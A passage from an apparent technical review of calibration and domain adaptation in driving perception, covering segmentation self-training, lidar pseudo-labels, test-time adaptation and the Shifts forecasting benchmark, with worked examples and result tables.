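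Suppose the night images contain 1,000 pixels of pedestrians, 400 of them invalid. A model that never abstains labels 500 of the visible pixels and 100 of the invalid ones correctly, and mistakes 100 other pixels for pedestrians. Its IoU is 600/1,100, or 0.55. With a confidence threshold, the model abstains on all 400 invalid pixels and on 60 visible ones, 40 of which it had labelled correctly. UIoU counts the abstentions on invalid pixels as correct, so if the number of false pedestrian pixels stays the same, the score is (460 + 400)/1,100, or 0.78. If the model abstained on 400 visible pixels instead of the invalid ones, its score would fall.

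Sakaridis and colleagues tested four models, three of them adapted to night images. Each model's best UIoU was two to three points higher than its ordinary IoU, so confidence was generally lower in the invalid regions, where people could not tell what was there. But a quarter of the labelled pixels were invalid, and such a small gain suggests that the models remained confident in many of them. The researchers also chose the best threshold using the test images, whereas a vehicle would need one chosen in advance.

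UIoU rewards a model for ordering its confidences usefully, not for being calibrated. It also penalises abstaining on a visible pedestrian as much as labelling the pedestrian as road, although a vehicle could slow down in response to an abstention.

Wrong labels are another problem at night. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 labelled night images in BDD100K and found severe errors in about 70% of them, such as dark sky labelled as building. A model that confidently recognised that sky would be scored as confidently wrong.

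## Segmentation models trained on game images and adapted to real streets

Labelling street images is slow and error-prone. According to *DAFormer* (Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), labelling every pixel takes 1.5 hours for one Cityscapes image and 3.3 hours for one image in bad weather. A video game can supply labels along with its images, but models trained on game images do badly on real streets. Engineers therefore adapt them with unlabelled real photographs, using the models' own predictions as labels. This could make a model more confident in its mistakes, but in the main study of the question, adaptation reduced calibration error by 22% to 50%, depending on the method and the datasets.

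### Learning from a game

The GTA5 dataset contains 24,966 images from *Grand Theft Auto V*, labeled with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. According to *Masked Representation Modeling for Domain-Adaptive Segmentation* (2025), the images show American-style virtual cities from a vehicle's viewpoint, so a model adapted to Cityscapes faces a different style of street as well as real images instead of rendered ones. SYNTHIA has 9,400 images and covers 16 of the classes. *CoPT* (2025) describes tests of synthetic-to-real adaptation as imitating a common industry practice, in which companies build their own synthetic training data.

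Hoyer and colleagues trained SegFormer on GTA5 alone, and it had an mIoU of 45.6 on Cityscapes. Training on Cityscapes labels gave 76.4. Their adaptation method, DAFormer, reached 68.3 without any Cityscapes labels. It uses two copies of a network, called the teacher and the student, and repeats these steps:

1. Train the student on a game image with its true labels.
2. Run the teacher on a real image and take the most probable class at each pixel as the pseudo-label.
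3. Find the share of pixels where the teacher's confidence exceeds 0.968. This share is the image's weight.
4. Change the colours of the real image, blur it and paste in parts of a game image. Train the student to reproduce the labels, multiplying the loss on pseudo-labels by the weight.
5. Move the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's.

If $\phi$ stands for the teacher's parameters and $\theta$ for the student's, the last step is

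$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\phi + (1-\alpha)\theta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher is roughly an average of the student over the last thousand steps, so its pseudo-labels change slowly.

Calibration affects this training because an overconfident teacher passes the 0.968 threshold at more pixels, which gives its mistakes more weight. Relying on confident pixels also has a drawback when the teacher is right. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that it limits learning to part of the target data, and uses a segmentation foundation model to learn from more of the remaining pixels.

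### Confirmation bias

If the teacher confidently labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the student learns the same mistake, and step 5 passes it back to the teacher. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias. Training on wrong predictions raises the model's confidence in them and makes them harder to correct.

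The training loss explains why confidence rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is $p-y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class and $y$ is its label. Suppose the student gives a pixel a probability of 0.7 for road and 0.3 for pavement, and the pseudo-label is road. The gradient for road is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 whether the pixel actually shows road or pavement, so in both cases training keeps raising the road logit until the probability reaches 1.

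Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, found that training image classifiers with pseudo-labels on many unlabelled images, alongside a few labelled ones, made them more accurate but worse calibrated than training on the labelled images alone. For one class of photographs, the largest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, found a similar trade-off: adapting image classifiers to new kinds of picture raised both accuracy and ECE. However, most of their methods trained the network to give source and target images similar internal features and did not use pseudo-labels.

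In street scenes, confirmation bias can almost eliminate a rare class. Three earlier self-training methods had an IoU of 0% or 1% for trains on Cityscapes, while DAFormer reached 65%, partly because it trains more often on game images that contain rare classes. Hoyer and colleagues found that the network ended up less accurate on classes it learned late in training. They attribute this to an early preference for common classes, which self-training then reinforced.

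### Calibration before and after adaptation

*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) measured the calibration of adapted segmentation models and proposed a way to improve it. The table gives ECE in percent for DAFormer. The corrections in the middle rows all start from the adapted model.

| Model | GTA5 to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 21.0 | 27.1 | 32.7 |
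| Adapted, no correction | 12.6 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Temperature fitted on source | 10.3 | 16.6 | 20.2 |
| Local temperatures fitted on source | 9.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 9.1 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| PseudoCal | 8.2 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| DA-Cal | 5.8 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Trained on target labels | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

Self-training lowered calibration error in all three transfers, as did the three other self-training methods in the study. A temperature fitted on source images removed only 11% to 18% of the remaining error, while DA-Cal removed about half.

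*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) fits a temperature using only unlabelled target images. It blends two of these images in proportions of 65 to 35 and labels the blend with the class the model predicted for the dominant image. It then runs the model on the blend, counts the answer as right if it matches that label, and fits the temperature to the results. The idea is that blending changes the model's answer mainly where the original prediction was close to a boundary between classes, and such predictions are also the most likely to be wrong.

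The blending is essential because, on unblended images, a model's predictions always match its own pseudo-labels. In one image-classification test, fitting a temperature directly to pseudo-labels raised ECE from 16.4% to 32.5%, while PseudoCal reduced it to 4.4%. The evidence for why PseudoCal works is weaker. Across nine tests, the model's answers on a blend and on its dominant image were both right or both wrong in 61% to 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But PseudoCal requires only a similar overall pattern of right and wrong answers, not a match for each image.

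More accurate adaptation methods now exist. *Rein++* (2025) adapts foundation models and, when adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC, scored 8.0 mIoU points higher than MIC, one of the other methods in *DA-Cal*. Its adaptation tests measured accuracy but not calibration.

### Why calibration error fell

Self-training can make a model more confident but less overconfident, if accuracy rises more than confidence does. Suppose an unadapted model is right on 70% of pixels, with an average confidence of 0.90. After self-training, it is right on 85%, with an average confidence of 0.97. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level both before and after self-training, its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.12. It makes half as many errors, but it may be more confident in those that remain. The lower ECE in *DA-Cal* therefore does not rule out confirmation bias.

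The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast with Mishra and colleagues. Their labelled and unlabelled images came from the same collections. A model trained on a game is badly overconfident on real streets before adaptation, so a large gain in accuracy can remove a lot of calibration error.

*DA-Cal* states that calibration did not improve in line with accuracy, but the difference was modest for DAFormer. Adaptation closed about 71% of the mIoU gap and 58% of the ECE gap between training on the game alone and training on Cityscapes labels. The mIoU figure is approximate because the game-only score comes from SegFormer, whose decoder differs slightly from DAFormer's.

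Calibration can also improve without real images. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained an older network on GTA5. Its ECE was 0.16% on other game images and 23.4% on Cityscapes. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colours of the game images during training reduced the ECE on Cityscapes to 6.5% and raised the share of correctly classified pixels from 60% to 84%.

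An ensemble of five networks by Cygert and colleagues reached an ECE of 1.1% on Cityscapes, against an average of 6.1% for its members. On game images, the ensemble was worse calibrated than its members, at 1.0% against 0.2%. Averaging predictions usually lowers confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident but not when they are already calibrated. The ensemble in *DA-Cal* may have helped less because its three networks differed only in their random starts, while Cygert and colleagues also varied the network design and the changes to the training images.

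### Averaging over classes

*DA-Cal* calculates ECE separately for each class and averages the results, so its ECE values are not comparable with those from studies that pool all pixels. For example, if 99% of pixels show road, with confidence 0.01 too high, and 1% show riders, with confidence 0.30 too high, pooled ECE is about 0.013 but the average over the two classes is 0.155.

Hu and colleagues pooled the pixels in their own segmentation tests. For an unadapted model moved from GTA5 to Cityscapes, ECE was 7.9% without correction, 5.7% with PseudoCal, 4.6% with a source temperature and 2.7% with an ensemble. In *DA-Cal*, by contrast, PseudoCal did better than both the source temperature and the ensemble. For models moved from SYNTHIA, PseudoCal did best in both studies, though only narrowly in *DA-Cal*. The two studies used different measures and models. PseudoCal depends on pseudo-labels,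 which should be more reliable after adaptation.

The model trained on target labels is also imperfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 6.3% on Cityscapes and 12.6% on ACDC. Its calibration was not corrected, so its ECE is not a lower limit, and DA-Cal achieved a lower ECE in two of the three transfers. When Hu and colleagues fitted a temperature using the true Cityscapes labels, pooled ECE fell to 0.5%.

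Part of the remaining error could also come from how it is measured. *DA-Cal* does not specify whether it groups pixels by true class or predicted class. Suppose 80 pixels show pedestrians and 20 show riders, all too far away to tell apart, and the model labels every pixel as pedestrian with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy, so pooled ECE is 0. If the pixels are grouped by true class, however, accuracy is 1 for pedestrians and 0 for riders. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.2 and 0.8, which average to 0.5 across the two classes.

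### The argument from soft and hard pseudo-labels

A hard pseudo-label names one class. A soft pseudo-label keeps the teacher's probabilities for all classes, such as 0.7 for road and 0.3 for pavement. The DA-Cal method rests on an argument about the difference:

1. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its probability for each class equals the true probability of that class given the image.
2. Soft labels made from those probabilities then give the same expected training loss as hard labels.
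3. In practice, training on soft labels alone gives much lower accuracy than training on hard labels.
4. The probabilities are therefore not perfectly calibrated, and miscalibration is the main reason for the lower accuracy.

The table gives the supporting results for DAFormer from GTA5 to Cityscapes, in percent.

| Pseudo-labels | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 8.6 |
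| Soft, calibrated with DA-Cal | 67.5 | 6.8 |
| Hard and soft | 68.6 | 10.5 |
| Hard and calibrated soft | 69.4 | 5.8 |

The first premise requires the model's probabilities to be the true ones for each image, which is a stronger condition than calibration. A model that ignored the image and gave every pixel the overall class frequencies would be calibrated but would not meet this condition.

The second premise holds only if the hard label is sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so that the pixel in the example is labeled "road" 70% of the time. DAFormer instead always takes the most probable class. With that hard label, the student minimizes its loss by giving road a probability of 1, whereas with the soft label it does so by giving road a probability of 0.7. The two kinds of label therefore train the student differently even if the teacher is perfectly calibrated, so a difference in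 accuracy alone is not evidence of miscalibration. The measured ECE does show that the model was miscalibrated, but not that this caused the lower accuracy.

A rival explanation is that soft labels give a weak training signal. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that a model already minimises the loss on its own soft labels, so training on them may not change it. In the road example, the gradient is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Hard labels always push the model to change. In that paper's experiment on rotated handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.8% with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. The argument applies less strictly to DAFormer, because its student receives an altered image and its teacher lags behind the student, but the signal could still be weak. A weak signal would also explain why soft labels reduced ECE, since they don't push every confidence towards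 1.

The best evidence for miscalibration is that calibrating the soft labels restored 6.2 of the 7.0 lost mIoU points. The rival explanation also fits this result, because DA-Cal uses low temperatures where predictions seem reliable, which sharpens the soft labels and makes them more like hard ones. Training on soft labels sharpened by a fixed amount, regardless of the effect on calibration, would help distinguish the two explanations.

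Arazo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than hard ones for image classification. Their method included a penalty that concentrated the probabilities on one class, because training could otherwise stall for lack of guidance. Soft labels can therefore work well if something else keeps the training signal strong. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the last 0.8 points of lost mIoU to differences in how training proceeds with soft and hard labels.

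### Training the temperature network

DA-Cal adds a small network that predicts a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits, as local temperature scaling does. Without labels for the real images, it cannot fit those temperatures to true outcomes there. It instead judges them by whether they help the student learn. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the teacher on a game image and a real image. Divide its logits by the predicted temperatures and turn the results into soft labels.
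2. Make a temporary copy of the student and train it for one step on these soft labels. Only its final layers change, which limits the computation.
3. Paste parts of the game image into the real one. Measure the copy's loss on this mixed image, using true labels for the game parts and hard pseudo-labels for the real parts.
4. Adjust the temperature network in the direction that would have made this loss smaller, and discard the copy.
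5. Train the actual student on the game labels and on a different mixed image, with both hard and calibrated soft pseudo-labels. Then update the teacher.

If $\psi$ stands for the temperature network's parameters, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{soft}}(\theta,\psi), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\nabla_\psi L_{\text{mix}}(\theta'(\psi)),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here set the step sizes. The soft labels depend on $\psi$, so the copy's parameters $\theta'$ do too. The chain rule then shows how a change in the temperatures would have changed the copy's loss on the mixed image. An earlier image-classification method, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), also trained its teacher and student together to reduce confirmation bias.

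The two mixed images contain different halves of the game image's classes, so the temperature network and the student learn from different mixtures. Using the same classes in both images raised ECE from 5.8% to 6.4%.

This training does not measure calibration on real images, because only the game parts have true labels. If the teacher confidently labels wet road as pavement, a copy that repeats the mistake gets a low loss in step 3, and that loss does not push the temperature network to lower the confidence there. The large fall in ECE on Cityscapes suggests that much of what the network learns from the game still applies to real streets.

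Using the image as well as the logits as input lowered ECE from 7.9% to 5.8% in this transfer. The image also usually helped local temperature scaling on ACDC. In the DA-Cal temperature maps, temperatures were higher at the edges of objects and, in bad weather, on distant or partly hidden objects.

DA-Cal lengthened DAFormer's training from 16.2 to 22.5 hours. The version with the lowest ECE also runs the temperature network in the vehicle. Another version had an ECE almost as low, at 6.0%. It builds the temperatures into the training loss, so the vehicle runs only the segmentation network.

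## Adapting without labels: lidar pseudo-labels and updates during driving

Self-training made segmentation models both more accurate and better calibrated on real streets. Engineers adapt lidar detectors in a similar way, but their pseudo-labels are boxes, which can have the wrong size or position as well as the wrong class. Engineers can adapt a detector on recorded scans before deployment or keep updating it while the vehicle drives. Both approaches usually raise accuracy, sometimes nearly to that of a detector trained on target labels. None of the lidar studies below compared confidence with precision before and after adaptation, so the evidence on overconfidence is indirect.

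### Scoring boxes and storing them

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, introduced a procedure that newer lidar methods still use as a baseline:

1. Train the detector on labelled source scans with random object scaling.
2. Run it on unlabelled target scans. An added part of the network predicts each box's IoU with the real object, and this prediction becomes the box's score.
3. Turn every box that scores at least 0.6 into a pseudo-label. Leave the regions of boxes between 0.25 and 0.6 out of training, and treat anything lower as background.
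4. Compare the new boxes with a memory of earlier pseudo-labels. Where two overlap, keep the one with the higher score. If a stored box has no match twice in a row, stop training on it, and delete it after a third time.
5. Continue training on the pseudo-labels, rotating and rescaling the scans more strongly as training goes on. Return to step 2 after every two passes through the data.

Later that year, *ST3D++* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) made two main changes. It mixed labelled source scans into step 5 and replaced the score with a weighted average of the predicted IoU and the ordinary classification confidence. Predicted IoU worked well for cars but less well for pedestrians, which resemble poles and trees. The table gives the share of boxes that were right in each score interval.

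| Score | Car, predicted IoU | Car, classification | Pedestrian, predicted IoU | Pedestrian, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | – | 0.94 |

This table is close to a reliability diagram. The classification confidences are nearly calibrated for cars, but for pedestrians, confidences above 0.6 are too low. The predicted IoUs estimate how well a box fits, not the chance that it is correct, so they would look overconfident at the low end, as they do here, even if they were exact. Every car box with a predicted IoU below 0.7 would then fail the usual IoU test. The table gives no box counts or figures for source scans, so it cannot show how much the shift changed calibration.

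### How a confident error survives

Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes in its home city and another 100 after a shift, and ST3D's thresholds decide how to use them.

| Score | Use in training | Home city: boxes (right) | After the shift: boxes (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Label | 60 (54) | 40 (28) |
| 0.4 | Ignored | 20 (8) | 40 (24) |
| 0.1 | Background | 20 (2) | 20 (4) |

In the home city, the scores are calibrated and 10% of the labels are wrong. After the shift, 12 of the 40 labels (30%) are wrong, and the threshold excludes 24 correct boxes that score 0.4. D-ECE rises from 0 to 0.18, with overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at lower scores. A higher threshold would not remove the 12 errors, because they score as high as the correct labels.

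Now suppose retraining lifts 20 of the 24 ignored objects over the threshold and raises every label's score to 0.95. The detector then has 60 labels, of which 48 are right. Their precision has risen from 0.7 to 0.8, and the gap between confidence and precision has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.15. Both measures have improved, but the detector still makes the same 12 errors, now with higher confidence.

ST3D's memory can preserve such errors. Because it keeps the higher of two matching scores, a stored score never falls while the detector keeps finding the box. If a pole scores 0.7 as a pedestrian in one round and 0.3 in the next, the memory keeps it as a pedestrian label with a score of 0.7. The memory would remove it only if the detector scored it below 0.25 three times in a row. The memory still helped overall. In a version that also used the average size of German cars, removing the rule for unmatched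 boxes lowered average precision for KITTI cars from 73.4 to 70.9.

In the same version, Yang and colleagues varied the score threshold for pseudo-labels. Average precision was 70.2 at a threshold of 0.5, 73.4 at 0.6 and 66.2 at 0.7. Too low a threshold lets in wrong boxes, and too high a threshold leaves too few labels. If a new lidar lowered every score by 0.1, keeping the threshold at 0.6 would therefore do much the same damage as raising it to 0.7.

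The best evidence that self-training can preserve errors comes from car size. When a detector trained on Waymo was tested on KITTI without adaptation, it scored 27.5. Self-training without random object scaling raised the score only to 34.8, while random scaling without self-training raised it to 54.7 and the two together to 61.8. The detector's first pseudo-labels were probably too large for German cars, so retraining on them taught it to keep drawing oversized boxes. Predicted IoU could not reliably flag these errors, because the network had learned to predict it from American cars.

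### How much of the accuracy gap closes

Lidar studies often report how much of the gap to a detector trained on target labels an adaptation method closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{adapted}} - \text{AP}_{\text{unadapted}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{target-trained}} - \text{AP}_{\text{unadapted}}}.$$

The table gives 3D average precision for cars with the detector SECOND-IoU, followed by the percentage of the gap closed. The two methods from 2021 are now outdated. DTS (2023) varies the number of lidar beams during training, and GroupEXP-DA (2024) sorts objects into groups that the source and target data share. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2026) introduces MMAssist.

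| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 17.9 | 27.5 | 17.2 |
| ST3D | 54.1 (65.2%) | 61.8 (74.7%) | 20.2 (16.7%) |
| ST3D++ | 62.4 (80.0%) | 65.6 (83.0%) | 20.9 (20.8%) |
| DTS | 66.6 (87.6%) | 71.5 (95.7%) | 23.0 (32.8%) |
| GroupEXP-DA | 68.2 (90.5%) | 73.7 (100.4%) | 24.4 (40.7%) |
| MMAssist | 69.8 (93.3%) | 70.4 (93.3%) | 24.6 (41.8%) |
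| Trained on the target | 73.5 | 73.5 | 34.9 |

The *ST3D* paper reports 59.5% for its transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, and Zhao and colleagues repeat the figure, but calculating it from the scores in either paper gives about 65%.

A detector that closes 100% of the gap could still be better, because it was trained on far more labelled cars than the one trained on KITTI. KITTI has only 3,712 training scans, while Waymo has about 158,000.

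Much of the improvement on KITTI came from better-fitting boxes. ST3D++ raised the unadapted nuScenes detector's score from 79.2 to 87.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 17.9 to 62.4 at 0.7.

All the methods did much worse when adapting from Waymo to nuScenes, whose lidar is sparser. Yang and colleagues explain that a detector trained on dense scans tends to give boxes low confidence where points are few, so too few pass the threshold. The detector isn't necessarily underconfident there, because its boxes may also be wrong more often.

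During training, MMAssist uses an image detector to add pseudo-labels for objects more than 30 metres away that the lidar detector misses. The network also learns to match its lidar features to features of the images and of text descriptions of the objects. In a test that adapted the PointPillars detector from Waymo to KITTI, the extra labels raised average precision between 30 and 60 metres from 24.6 to 27.9. After training, the vehicle needs only lidar. However, the image detector only adds labels, so if the lidar detector confidently reports a pedestrian where the camera shows a pole, the false label stays.

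### Pooling detectors from several datasets

MS3D++ (2023) checks its labels against more than one detector's confidence. Tsai and colleagues pooled four detector designs, each trained separately on different source datasets. They ran each detector several times, merging a different number of recent scans each time, then combined overlapping boxes and tracked objects over time. A few strong detections of a parked car are enough to place a box around it in every scan where it appears.

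Pedestrians needed another check because real pedestrians and poles both tended to score between 0.3 and 0.6. In the early rounds, the method accepts only pedestrian tracks that move. Movement is separate evidence from the detector's scores, so this rule can reject a pole however confident the detector is, but it also rejects people standing still.

In adapting from Lyft and nuScenes to Waymo, MS3D++ raised average precision for vehicles from 45.0 to 52.8. Training on Waymo labels gave 61.3, so MS3D++ closed 48% of the gap. ST3D, which trained the same kind of detector on its own pseudo-labels, scored 43.7, slightly below the score without adaptation.

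Pooling also introduced confident errors. Detectors trained on nuScenes had learned to give high confidence to distant objects hit by a single ring of points, and they produced many false boxes on Waymo's denser scans. Adding these detectors to the pool lowered average precision for pedestrians within 30 metres from 57.1 to 46.8. Tsai and colleagues restored the precision by discarding these detectors' pedestrian boxes.

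They also measured the pseudo-labels after each of four training rounds. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, recall (the share of real pedestrians with a label) rose from 0.043 to 0.431, while precision fell from 0.906 to 0.802. They call this a minor trade-off. Per 1,000 real pedestrians, correct labels rose from 43 to 431 and false ones from about 4 to about 106. The gain is worth having if missed pedestrians matter most, but each round trained the detector on more false pedestrians than the last.

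Tsai and colleagues also state that the detectors' scores become better calibrated after a few rounds. They say this because a threshold then separates real pedestrians from false ones more easily. That describes a better ranking of errors rather than better calibration, and they do not report a measurement of calibration error.

### Why minimising entropy raises confidence

In test-time adaptation, the detector changes while it works through new scans. *Test-time Correction* (2024) lists three common ways to do this: minimising entropy, training on a task that needs no labels, and adapting the statistics in the network's normalization layers. Tent, a 2021 method first developed for images, minimises entropy by adjusting those layers. Entropy is a measure of how undecided an output is. For a choice between two classes, with logit $z$ and probability $p=\sigma(z)$, it is

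$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $-z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

A descent step of size $\eta$ moves against this gradient:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,z\,p(1-p).$$

Each step moves $z$ further from zero, which raises the model's confidence in the class it already favours. The formula contains no true label, so this happens even when that class is wrong.

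Suppose a detector is calibrated on a set of boxes, giving each a confidence of 0.7 and getting 70% of them right. With $\eta=1$, one step raises their confidence to 0.74, and ten steps raise it to 0.94. If the same 70% are still right after ten steps, the detector is overconfident by 0.24. The confidence of a possible pedestrian detected at 0.3 instead falls to 0.26 after one step, further below any threshold for reporting it.

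The entropy gradient is largest at a confidence of about 0.82 and shrinks as confidence approaches 1. Training on a hard pseudo-label gives the favoured class a gradient of $p-1$, which is larger in size than the entropy gradient below a confidence of about 0.78 and smaller above it. At 0.7, the entropy gradient has a size of 0.18 and the pseudo-label gradient 0.30, while at 0.9 the sizes are 0.20 and 0.10.

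In a real network, the outputs share parameters, so their logits do not change independently. An update that makes the detector more confident about clearly visible cars can also correct a mistake elsewhere, and accuracy may then rise faster than confidence. Entropy minimisation can also improve the calibration of a detector that starts out underconfident. The derivation shows which way the objective pushes confidence, but it doesn't establish how well calibrated the adapted detector will be.

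### Averaged teachers and lidar results

CoTTA (2022) adapts continually, using a student and a teacher whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, as in DAFormer. The teacher labels altered copies of the input, and CoTTA regularly resets some of the student's parameters to their original values. If the teacher's labels are soft, the student moves towards the teacher's confidence rather than towards certainty, but it still learns the teacher's confident errors.

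*FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) compared these methods with four designed for three-dimensional detection. Reg-TTA3D (2024) uses the confidences of boxes to guide their refinement. MOS (2025) combines versions of the detector saved earlier in the run, and DUO (2025) reduces uncertainty about class and position. FIND splits the points in each predicted box into components at different spatial frequencies. It keeps the components that vary least between objects and uses the resulting detections as labels for a second copy of the detector, which receives disturbed points.

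The table gives 3D average precision for cars with SECOND-IoU, the percentage of the gap closed, and the processing time per scan on one graphics card.

| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 13.8 | 26.7 | – |
| Tent | 19.3 (9.3%) | 34.6 (16.8%) | 88 |
| CoTTA | 47.6 (56.7%) | 35.3 (18.4%) | 179 |
| Reg-TTA3D | 49.3 (59.6%) | 61.0 (73.4%) | 206 |
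| MOS | 51.1 (62.6%) | 64.2 (80.1%) | 3,088 |
| DUO | 50.1 (60.8%) | 62.4 (76.3%) | 158 |
| FIND | 54.7 (68.5%) | 67.1 (86.4%) | 194 |
| Trained on the target | 73.5 | 73.5 | – |

The best methods recovered most of the lost accuracy without a separate training phase. However, only Tent was fast enough to keep up with a lidar that makes ten scans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one.

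Adapting sometimes made the detector worse. When the detector moved from nuScenes to KITTI, Tent lowered its bird's-eye-view score from 45.5 to 45.1. Li and colleagues also tested the Waymo detector on KITTI scans with added faults. Under simulated motion blur, Tent lowered average precision from 10.2 to 7.4, while FIND raised it to 24.7. On scans altered to imitate another sensor, Tent scored 13.4 and CoTTA 13.3, compared with 14.2 without adaptation. Tent's losses fit the derivation, since entropy minimisation mostly reinforces wrong answers when a detector starts out mostly wrong, but accuracy scores cannot confirm that explanation.

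Reg-TTA3D relies on confidence more directly than the other methods, even though confidence becomes a less reliable measure of how well a box fits when the dataset changes. It still closed 60% to 73% of the gap, so the confidence scores must have remained somewhat informative.

### Calibration and long drives

Deshmukh and colleagues say an adapted detector should, among other things, keep its ECE on target data under a limit and find nearly as many objects there as it does on source data. Li and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether any of these methods would meet the ECE limit.

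Adaptation has had mixed effects on calibration in other tasks, raising ECE in the image-classification experiments of Wang, Long and colleagues but lowering it for the street scenes in *DA-Cal*. Both studies adapted their models before use, so they provide little evidence about a model that keeps updating during driving. A direct test would save copies of a lidar detector at intervals during a drive, run them all on the same labelled scans, and compare their D-ECE and their number of false boxes with confidence above 0.9.

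The length of the run matters because each update starts from the result of the last. KITTI's validation set has 3,769 scans, just over six minutes of driving at ten scans a second. If Li and colleagues used that set, their batches of eight scans gave about 470 updates. With the averaging rate of 0.999 used in MMAssist, the original detector would still contribute 62% of the teacher's weights after 470 updates. After an hour of driving, or 4,500 updates, it would contribute about 1%. A teacher that looks stable in a short test could have drifted far from the original detector by the end of an ordinary trip.

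Resetting parameters, as CoTTA does, limits this drift. If each update reset a random 1% of the parameters, each parameter would be reset about every 100 updates on average, or every 80 seconds of driving at the same rate. More frequent resets would keep the detector's confidences closer to their original values but erase more of what it had learned about the new city. *Test-time Correction* avoids the problem by leaving the detector's parameters unchanged and using feedback about missed objects to correct individual outputs.

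## The Shifts benchmark: forecasting vehicle motion in unfamiliar cities and weather

Motion forecasters predict what other road users will do next. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released a large dataset for testing these forecasters in unfamiliar cities and weather. Their own forecasters made errors 21% to 27% larger in these conditions than in familiar ones. The forecasters' uncertainty scores helped identify bad forecasts but were hardly better than chance at telling unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

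### Moscow for training, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor for testing

The test fleet of the Russian company Yandex recorded the 600,000 ten-second scenes. A forecaster receives the first five seconds of every vehicle's and pedestrian's track, along with a detailed map that includes lanes, crossings and traffic lights. It predicts a vehicle's position at 25 moments over the next five seconds. The standard split uses only some of the scenes.

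| Set | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | Dry | 388,406 |
| Development, familiar | Moscow | Dry | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, familiar | Moscow | Dry | 26,865 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | Dry, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

In this split, every test scene with rain or snow also comes from an unfamiliar place, so the results cannot show how much of the drop in performance came from the weather. It was probably a small part, because the published counts imply that at most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted evaluation scenes (21%) had any precipitation. The split leaves out 3,669 Moscow evaluation scenes with rain, sleet or snow, which a tester could use to measure the effect of weather alone.

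The scenes are harder to forecast than ordinary driving because Malinin and colleagues favoured those in which Yandex's own forecaster had made mistakes. The test vehicles' perception software, rather than human annotators, produced the true paths, and the team removed scenes in which that software had clearly failed. The benchmark therefore tests forecasting from mostly good tracks. It does not cover cases where a detector also does badly in the new city and passes its errors to the forecaster.

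### Scoring several paths at once

For each vehicle, a forecaster outputs up to five paths with confidences that add up to 1. It also outputs one uncertainty score for the whole forecast, which should be high when all the paths may be wrong.

One way to score the paths is to average their displacement errors, weighted by confidence, but this can favour a path that no vehicle would take. Suppose half of the vehicles at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, and they end up 10 metres to either side of the middle, give or take about a metre. A forecaster that gives each turn a confidence of 0.5 always has one path that ends 20 metres from the truth, so its weighted error at the end is 10.4 metres. A forecaster that predicts a single path straight ahead, where there is no road, has an error of only 10.0 metres.

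Malinin and colleagues therefore added a likelihood score, the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL). If $c_d$ is the confidence of path $d$, $s_t^{(d)}$ its predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ the true position, the score for one forecast is

$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln\sum_{d} c_d\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{25}\bigl\lVert y_t - s_t^{(d)}\bigr\rVert^2\right).$$

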